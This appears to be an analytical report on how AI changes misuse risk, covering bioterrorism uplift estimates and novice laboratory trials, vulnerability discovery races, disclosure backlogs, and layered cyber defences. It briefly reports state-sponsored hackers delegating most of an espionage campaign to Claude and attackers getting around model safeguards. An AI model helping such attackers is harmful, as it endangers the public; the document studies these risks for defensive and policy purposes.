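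Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, includes novices in his model, which estimates the chance that a lone individual deliberately causes an epidemic. He counts about 150,000 people with a relevant doctorate, 20 million with a science or engineering degree and 200 million others, all with enough money to try. He puts their chances of succeeding at the laboratory work at about 20%, 1% and 0.1%. In a hypothetical future where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, these become 40%, 11% and 1%, and the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a wide 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five professional-grade forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

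On Righetti's rounded central figures, people with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk at first, but less than a fifth with the AI coach. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift for a shorter chain. The three headcounts stay the same, but Righetti doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try in a given year (among graduates, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million). This increase is a small allowance for more people trying, and he sets it by judgement.

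### When people can join

Economists would usually derive the number of attackers from what an attack offers them. A person enters if

p · G > c + F

where G is the gain from a success, c the cost of an attempt, including the time spent learning how, and F the expected punishment, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. This is Herley's profit condition with punishment added, applied to each person who might become an attacker.

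Suppose 100,000 people could attempt a computer crime that pays 10,000 dollars. Their expected punishments are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 dollars, because some have much more to lose than others. At first an attempt costs 150 dollars and succeeds 2% of the time, so the expected gain before punishment is 50 dollars. Only the 5,000 people whose expected punishment is below 50 dollars try. AI then doubles the chance of success and cuts the cost to 10 dollars, which raises the expected gain before punishment to 390 dollars.

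| | People who try | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 5,000 | 100 |
| After, with the headcount fixed | 5,000 | 200 |
| After, with entry | 39,000 | 1,560 |

An analyst who holds the number of attackers fixed would forecast that successes double, but they rise almost sixteenfold. If AI lowered only the cost, c, and left the chance of success at 2%, that analyst would forecast no change, because c does not appear in the standard formula. The entry condition, which makes the number of attackers depend on c, gives 19,000 attempts and 380 successes.

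As c goes to zero, only expected punishment remains on the right-hand side. Cheap reasoning may help the police trace suspects, but arrests and trials still take human hours. If the police can catch only 500 people a year, the chance of being caught is 10% with the original 5,000 offenders and 1.3% with 39,000. The highest expected punishment in the population then falls from 1,000 dollars to about 130, well below the 390 dollars an attempt is worth, so all 100,000 people would find an attempt worthwhile. Crowding reduces entry, because offenders who compete for the same victims each earn less. If the gain dropped to 5,000 dollars while the chance of being caught stayed at 10%, 19,000 people would enter instead of 39,000.

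These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much the cost of cybercrime affects how many people take it up, but Murray and colleagues expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers. The condition fits fraud and extortion better than terrorism, where the gain isn't money and very few people want the outcome, however little an attack costs.

Even there, the time it takes to learn affects how many attackers persist. Righetti estimates from past plots and expert surveys that, of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If AI cut the learning time from a year to three months, four times as many would persist long enough to learn what they needed, even if no one became more motivated.

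AI companies can preserve some of the difficulty of carrying out an attack by having their models refuse dangerous requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. SaferAI's risk model assumes attackers get around such safeguards, so it leaves out any protection the safeguards provide.

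### The steps that machines do not do

The main objection to large estimates of uplift is that an attack is a chain of steps and only some of them are cognitive. The attacker may still have to obtain materials, work with their hands or avoid being noticed. If six steps each succeed 30% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.07% of the time. If AI makes the four cognitive steps certain, the chain succeeds 9% of the time, and better advice can't raise that further because the other two steps are physical.

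By the same arithmetic, the chain has become about 120 times more likely to succeed. That factor would be the same if the two physical steps were much harder. With a 3% chance at each, the chain's chance of success would rise from 0.0007% to 0.09%. So physical steps limit how high the risk can go, but they do not by themselves make the relative increase small.

The increase depends on whether AI can help with the hardest step. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits actors, and SaferAI's earlier *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives an example of such a bottleneck in cybercrime. Suppose five steps each succeed 90% of the time and a sixth succeeds 1% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If the hard step is cognitive and AI makes it certain to succeed,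 the total rises to 59%. If the hard step is physical and AI makes the other five certain, the total rises only to 1%. Righetti's interviewees mostly denied that biological attacks have a single decisive barrier. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that removing several multiplies the risk.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at another. Suppose instead that 30% of people can do everything and the other 70% can do nothing. Each step still succeeds 30% of the time, but so does the whole chain. Guaranteeing success at the four cognitive steps then changes nothing, because the people who lacked the knowledge also fail at the physical work. Real populations are somewhere between these extremes. The more strongly ability at one step correlates with ability at the others, the more common capable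 attackers already are and the less advice adds. Righetti allows for this by giving people who would succeed in the laboratory a better chance of overcoming the practical obstacles outside it.

Attackers can also try again. If a step has a 30% chance of success per attempt, someone who can try it five times has an 83% chance of completing it. Their chance of completing two such steps is 69%, compared with 9% if they could try each step only once. A physical step holds people back to the extent that each attempt uses up materials or time, or risks discovery. Cheap reasoning doesn't remove those limits, but a person can use it to work out what went wrong last time.

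In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, is much of an obstacle. They and their co-authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. Experts' intuitions about this differ widely, which is a good reason to test what novices can do in a laboratory.

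### What novices managed in the laboratory

The largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, they worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks.

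Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work, with higher completion numbers than the internet group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

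So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Outsiders also overestimated how many would finish. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group.

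Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 raised the accuracy of 57 novices, who worked only at computers, from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. AI made no clear difference on one set of long written answers.

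The AI models often gave the novices in the laboratory wrong advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND found when they reviewed the conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The AI group ordered its materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems. The physical steps may also have been an obstacle, since both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

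The trial therefore did not test what happens when the cognitive steps become certain to succeed. If AI raises the success rate of four of the six steps in the earlier example from 30% to 40%, the chain's success rate roughly triples, to 0.23%. If those four steps are certain to succeed, it rises to 9%. The trial found a modest effect with models from mid-2025, but the stronger models released since then could have a large one. Even with better advice, participants would still have to do the physical work. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, so their success rates are weak evidence of how many people could manage alone.

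In the control group, which had only the internet, 6.6% of these novices completed the core sequence. A standard formula that gave novices a 0% chance of success would therefore have been wrong for this part of the work even without AI. The middle skill classes also need monitoring. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

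Other laboratory trials have been too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one by Anthropic with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten participants, in which the AI group tended to do better. There is no comparable experiment for most kinds of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues rely on expert judgement because, as they point out, nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers.

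Laboratory trials are also slow, because participants need weeks to learn and cells take time to grow. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the newest model in the trial was six months old. Planning exercises are quicker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model helped novices plan a biological attack more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are still at an early stage.

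## The search for software flaws when both sides search cheaply

Looking for flaws in software is almost entirely reasoning, unlike growing a virus, which requires manual work. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, while software makers and independent researchers look for them to make repairs. In a contest where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, the odds don't change if the work gets easier by the same amount for both sides. The search for flaws works differently because both sides draw on the same limited supply.

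### The offence-defence balance

Political scientists first used the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, to explain wars over territory. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened and have more reason to attack preventively. Analysts often measure the balance by spending. If an attacker needs 3 million dollars of forces to overcome 1 million dollars of defences, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this measure treats the ratio as constant, as if 6 million dollars of forces would be just enough to overcome 2 million dollars of defences. A wall along half a border gives little protection because attackers can go round it, so doubling the budget to complete the wall much more than doubles the protection. Analysts therefore have to work out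 the balance separately for each level of investment.

In computer security the term has several other meanings. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the money spent, the damage done, the influence gained from being able to threaten an attack, and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn examines nine published arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI has no single effect on the balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is narrower and concerns the number of zero days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not.

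### A race through the same hundred flaws

Suppose a system contains N flaws. Let A be the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units that each yield one find on average until there is nothing left to find. Each side finds a random selection, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning the smaller of N and A. The defender has missed a share (N − min(N, D))/N of all flaws, and on average the same share of the attacker's finds. The expected number of zero days is therefore

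min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

At low effort, two random selections from a hundred flaws hardly overlap, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero day. If each side adds one unit of effort, the attacker gains almost one zero day and loses about a tenth of one. When each side finds about 90 flaws, the attacker gains only about a tenth of a zero day and loses almost one, because the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker might find next. The attacker has the most zero days when each side finds half the flaws.

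If both sides keep their budgets and the price of searching falls tenfold, each side's effort rises from 10 to 100 and the attacker's zero days fall from nine to none. If the price only halves, they rise to 16. Both sides' costs stay equal in these cases, so the changes come from the overall level of effort. If only the attacker's price falls tenfold, the attacker has 90 zero days, and if only the defender's does, the attacker has none. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects defenders eventually to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software. They warn that attackers may benefit most before then.

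Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this rise and fall:

- Local defence superiority: where the defender has full coverage of a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing. A repaired flaw is useless to the attacker.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender fully covers every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point.
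- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably does not meet the saturation condition, because a ship's interceptors would interfere with each other long before there were enough of them to block every incoming missile. More missiles on both sides would therefore keep favouring the attacker.

The model takes each side's effort as given. Suppose instead that each side chooses how hard to search, and that a zero day is worth 100,000 dollars to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount. If finding a flaw costs either side 50,000 dollars, the attacker breaks even when the defender has repaired half the flaws, and the defender breaks even when the attacker knows half of them. Each side therefore finds 50 of the 100 flaws, which leaves 25 zero days. If finding a flaw costs 10,000 dollars,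 the defender finds 90 and the attacker finds only 10, because if the attacker searched any harder, the defender would find it worthwhile to find and repair the rest. That leaves one zero day. At 99,000 dollars per flaw, the attacker would have about 98 zero days, and above 100,000 nobody would search. As searching gets cheaper, the number of zero days still peaks, but it does so as soon as searching becomes worthwhile.

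This result holds only if the defender suffers from the attacks. A volunteer who maintains free software may lose the equivalent of only 5,000 dollars when criminals exploit a flaw in it. If finding each flaw costs 10,000 dollars, the volunteer doesn't search and the attacker finds all 100 flaws.

### Shared finds and new flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws the two sides find are unrelated, which is doubtful when both use similar tools. In the extreme case, flaws come in a fixed order of difficulty and each side finds the easiest first. If the attacker's effort A exceeds the defender's effort D, the attacker then has A − D zero days. If their efforts are equal or the defender's is greater, it has none, however easy searching becomes. If the defender's effort is 50 and the attacker's is 60, the attacker has ten zero days, the flaws ranked 51 to 60 in difficulty. It would have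 30 if the finds were unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automation might increase the overlap between the two sides' finds, which would favour the defender.

There are signs that different searchers find the same flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes duplicate reports to curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, from people who run the same tools. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counts 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, the security company VulnCheck, mentions a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL for which another firm, AISLE, had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. All of these finders were defenders, but the overlap suggests that attackers with the same tools would find many of the same flaws. An attacker with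 a better model could still find others.

The model also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but developers keep adding new ones. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to rising "security debt", so AI may speed up the introduction of flaws as well as their discovery. Defenders can reach saturation only if they find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

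### When repair takes longer than discovery

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but attackers can still exploit it until it is repaired. Suppose developers introduce ten flaws a day, defenders find each one at once, and repair takes 30 days. About 10 × 30 = 300 known flaws are then open at any time. If each flaw had previously stayed hidden for 300 days, the total would have been 3,300. Instant discovery eliminates 3,000 of these, but better search can't reduce the remaining 300. Halving the repair time would eliminate 150. If attackers also find flaws at once, they know about all 300 too, so what matters is how long repair takes rather than how hard flaws are to find.

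The delay can stay at 30 days only if the people making repairs keep up with new flaws. If ten flaws arrive each day and staff can fix only eight, the queue grows by 730 a year and the wait keeps getting longer. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) criticises recent AI-assisted approaches for assuming immediate patching and overlooking this backlog. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's connected systems with a constant supply of new flaws and limited repair capacity. In its simulations, overloaded staff also become worse at choosing what to repair first, and faster discovery alone is not enough to protect the company.

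Faster repair alone may not be enough either. In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow while the flaw is open. In one of its scenarios, patching capacity improves enough but discovery does not, and the growth in attackers overtakes the defence.

A repair can also help attackers, because a public change to a program's code shows where the flaw was, and even a released fix protects only those who install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits. This makes embargoes, the periods of secrecy before an announcement, less effective. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that it used to be very hard to find fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but not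 in the version people use, and that it is now very easy.

### Secret stockpiles

Governments and criminals are believed to store zero days for later use. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four. In 2005, Eric Rescorla argued that defenders are unlikely to find the same flaws that attackers have, so defensive searching does little to reduce the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. If each side finds 100 out of 10,000 flaws, then 99 of the attacker's 100 are zero days.

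*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart at the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero days. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter did not survive for 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After one year, others had found and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of a given stockpile. If that rate stayed constant each year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, so the two figures cannot describe one steady process. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a Black Hat conference presentation of the results, cautions that the rediscovery rate can change significantly with the time interval examined. The 5.7% also excludes flaws that rivals found and kept secret.

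Rediscovery can also happen suddenly. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went undetected for three years until two teams found it within a few days of each other.

The RAND figures seemed to support hoarding flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, American officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one. Economists have also modelled disclosure, but Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that this mostly theoretical literature treats the probability of finding a flaw as a parameter. For the limit test, that probability must depend on the cost of searching.

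Take two rival states that use the same software. One has a flaw that is worth v a year to it for spying. If the rival has found the flaw too, it can do harm worth H a year. Let q be the probability that the rival has found it. If disclosure would end both the benefit and the danger, the state should hoard the flaw only if

v > q · H

With v at 1 million dollars and H at 10 million, hoarding a flaw is better than disclosing it as long as q is below 10%. If RAND's 5.7% is a fair guess at q, keeping the flaw is worth 430,000 dollars a year. But in the search model, q is the share of all flaws that the rival has found, A/N. If cheaper searching raises q to 50%, keeping the flaw costs 4 million dollars a year more than disclosing it. As searching becomes free for both sides, q approaches 1, and a state should hoard only if its gain from the flaw exceeds the harm the rival could do with it, which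 can still happen with software that mainly the rival uses.

Slow repair weakens the case for disclosure. If announcing the flaw lets attackers do $2 million in damage before users install the fix, disclosure pays only when q is above 30%.

### What AI systems have found

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at finding software flaws than its predecessors. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

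Few sources report the cost per flaw found. Mosk reports that Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits to the project. Even if the partners had spent all of it in the first month, each serious flaw would have cost less than 10,000 dollars in credits. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour Mythos run in which the security company Chainguard's system validated over a dozen flaws in one open-source project, most of which let an outsider run code without logging in. In the 2025 test on browser extensions, model use cost about 14 dollars per confirmed flaw. None of these figures includes the time people spend checking the results.

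Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to these projects, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
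| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. By November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

Outsiders have doubts about Anthropic's figures. Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger showed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic probably also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced, and it sent 3,225 of its reports without independent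 review. But even if maintainers had patched twice as many flaws as the dashboard shows, about three quarters of the reports would still be unresolved.

Stenberg reports that each curl report takes hours to days to assess, but that confirmed problems are usually quick to fix. Human attention is therefore the main constraint, at least for curl. Anthropic says that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Pesoli (2026) points out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that maintainers' capacity does not grow automatically with the number of reports.

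Better filtering helps, as in a pilot where GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Automated repair is less reliable. About half of AI-written patches fail, according to research discussed in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

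Large firms seem to have coped better. Mosk compared 13 firms in the Glasswing project with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', but rose only about 40% relative to other large firms' over a shorter period. The Glasswing firms repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, but before the project they had fixed within 90 days only 28% of the flaws reported through one large disclosure programme. Mosk could study only flaws that firms had disclosed. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while disclosures rose by an estimated 470 or so a month, so there may be a large hidden backlog.

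Attackers exploit few published flaws, but they often do so quickly. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, attackers had exploited 2.4% of those in the Glasswing firms' products. In 57% of these cases, exploitation had begun by the day of publication. For other large non-Chinese firms, the median delay was six days. In Mosk's data, attackers exploit about 1% of published flaws within three months. The Cloud Security Alliance says they exploit 28.3% within 24 hours, but that figure probably refers only to flaws that attackers exploited at all. Attackers first exploited only five of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws in the 90 days after publication, which is too few to tell yet whether Mythos has changed the delay.

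### How to tell whether defenders have passed the peak

In the search model, defenders have passed the peak when more searching by both sides leaves attackers with fewer zero days. The most direct evidence of this would be a fall in the number of zero days that attackers use. Mosk found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, but the number of such flaws did not change. If a firm goes from 4 zero days among 400 published flaws to 4 among 900, the share falls by more than half, but attackers still have 4 zero days. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero days a month combined, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months. Attackers had also developed most of the zero days they used in that period before the project began.

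Attackers did not have Mythos during that time, so the data mainly show what happened when searching became easier for defenders. This advantage may not last long. Mosk cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. Repairs often take more than 90 days, so much of that lead can pass before a flaw is fixed.

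Another sign would be a large overlap between independent searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws and have only five in common, the first team has probably found about 5% of the total, so there are probably about 2,000 flaws. If they have 90 in common, the total is about 111. Teams that use the same model will overlap more, which makes this estimate too low. Stronger evidence would be a new and better model finding almost nothing in code that defenders had already searched and repaired.

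Firefox was far from saturation in spring 2026, when Mythos found ten times as many flaws in it as its predecessor had. For curl, one of the most closely examined programs in the world, Garrity reports that Mythos produced five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability. But by October Stenberg was describing a large and continuing flow of good reports, which suggests that curl's defenders were further from saturation than the Mythos result might have implied. Some of those reports, however, were about ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

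The number of known but unpatched flaws would also have to fall. In Anthropic's figures for open-source software, that number tripled between May and November 2026, as maintainers patched about one flaw for every seven new reports.

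## Layered defences against unlimited varied attempts

An unpatched flaw does not always lead to a break-in, because most organisations have several defences, such as passwords, firewalls, antivirus software and limits on what each account may do. Security specialists call this defence in depth, and mass attacks seldom got through it. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can repeat the same attack millions of times, but a defence that stops the first attempt usually stops the rest. Getting further took a person who could think of a new approach after each failure, and few targets were worth that person's time.

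AI agents can now do much of this thinking. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers left 80 to 90% of the work to Claude. The campaign had only about thirty targets, but the number of varied attempts now depends more on what each one costs than on how many hackers a state employs. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in an op-ed that defence in depth could break down against adaptive attackers at this scale, according to CSET's summary, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). The mathematics in Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) is more encouraging.

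### How layers keep up with attempts

Suppose an intruder has to get past n defences, and each fails against a given attempt with probability p. If the defences fail independently of one another, one attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. If the attempts are also independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p^n)^N

While this chance is small, it is roughly N · p^n. A million identical copies count as a single attempt.

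In Lohn's example, ten defences each fail 43% of the time, so only about one attempt in 4,600 gets past all ten. Five attempts carry a breach risk of 0.1%, but if an attacker makes five million, about a thousand would succeed. Each extra layer stops 57% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, so 17 more layers bring the risk from five million attempts below 0.1%.

| Varied attempts | Layers needed if each fails 43% of the time | Layers needed if each fails 86% of the time |
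|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 56 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 102 |
| 5 million | 27 | 148 |
| 5 billion | 35 | 194 |

If attackers' budgets stay the same and the price of an attempt falls 13-fold a year, the defender in the middle column needs about three more layers each year, a small increase compared with the growth in attempts. The last column, which assumes AI makes each attempt twice as likely to get past a layer, is more worrying. The defender there needs 56 layers against five attempts, more than it would need against five billion attempts of the original quality.

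Layers also hinder legitimate users, as Lohn acknowledges. If each layer wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate activity, ten layers block about 10% of it and 27 layers block 24%. Cheap reasoning should help, because a defender who can investigate every alarm can tolerate stricter settings.

Under the limit test, no fixed number of layers is safe, because enough attempts will eventually succeed. With 27 layers, the chance of a breach reaches 50% after about 5.5 billion attempts. The defender therefore has to keep adding layers as attackers become able to make more attempts, though the number of layers only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

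### Faults that several layers share

The calculation depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single fault opens every layer at once, perhaps because one administrator's account controls them all or the same AI model monitors them all. The breach risk is then at least 1%, even with a thousand layers. Lohn listed such common-mode failures among the features of the internet in his 2025 survey of cyber conflict.

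This problem gets worse when attackers can make many more attempts, because somebody is then more likely to find the fault. If there is a 1% chance that the fault exists, and one attempt in 10,000 would find it, five attempts add only 0.0005 percentage points to the breach risk. Five million attempts would almost certainly find any such fault, so they add almost the full percentage point. Layers that have held for years against a few human attackers give a defender little evidence that they are independent. Spending money to make the layers independent, for instance by buying from different suppliers, may then be more worthwhile than adding another layer.

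Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. Five million attempts by copies of one model will probably repeat many of the same ideas, so they may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that an attacker who fails has to start over. Lohn therefore considers attackers who learn. Once such an attacker gets past a layer, that layer stays open to them and they can work on the next. They fail (1 − p)/p times per layer on average, and eventually get through every layer unless the defender notices. A defender who notices removes the attacker and repairs whatever they broke.

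Lohn's example has 15 layers. Each takes 20 tries to break on average, and the defender notices one failed try in 20. An attacker then fails 15 × 19 = 285 times on the way in. The chance that all 285 failures go unnoticed is 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that the chance of at least one of 100,000 attackers getting in is below 5%.

This figure is much too low, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers break a layer on the first or second try, which leaves the defender little to notice, and among 100,000 attackers these lucky ones are the most likely to get in. If d is the chance of noticing a failed try, the chance of passing one layer unnoticed is

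p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

This is 51% in the example, while Lohn's method implies 38%. Over 15 layers the gap grows to a factor of about 100, and the risk of a breach is about 99%. The defender needs 22 layers to bring that risk below 5%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Each layer stops about half of the remaining attackers, so doubling the number of attackers requires only about one more layer. But the correction shows that adding layers helps most. In Lohn's approximation, doubling the number of layers, the number of tries each layer takes, or the detection rate helps about equally. With the correction, doubling the layers to 30 reduces the risk to 0.02%, while doubling either of the others leaves it near 1%.

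Attackers can also learn about the defences before they start. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares intruders who know where the defender has placed its detectors, intruders who can only estimate this, and intruders who know nothing. The defender does best against intruders who know nothing. Such intruders become less common when reconnaissance takes little effort, although defenders can respond by rearranging their networks or planting false information.

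Lohn's results are less favourable to the defender when only the attacker gets faster. Suppose an intruder takes as long to pass a layer as the defender takes, on average, to notice an intruder there. The chance of passing 20 layers unnoticed is then about two in a billion. If both sides become ten times faster, this chance stays the same, and the defender needs only two or three more layers to offset the larger number of attacks possible each day. If only the attacker becomes ten times faster, the chance rises to 14%, and the defender needs 200 layers to restore the original odds. Lohn doubts that attackers can speed up every step, because people still take time to open a phishing email and large files take time to copy. Defenders can also slow attackers down deliberately, for example by locking an account after several wrong passwords.

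### A spending rule that takes the threat as given

Companies that want to know how much to spend on all this have long had a rule from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm faces an attack with probability t. The attack succeeds with probability v and then costs the firm λ, so the expected loss is v · t · λ. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), with each further dollar achieving less than the one before. The firm chooses z to maximise

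(v − S(z, v)) · t · λ − z

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of formulas for S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending level z never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Under those formulas, if the expected loss is $1 million, the best z is at most about $370,000.

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat probability t as a constant, assuming that "the firm cannot invest to reduce the threat". Security spending in their model makes attacks fail but doesn't deter them. They also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from the model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets the threat vary over time. In one of its simulations, each attack sets off 0.6 further attacks on average, which raises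 the long-run attack rate from 27 to 67.5. The defender can spend more during a wave of attacks, but this spending doesn't change how the waves arrive.

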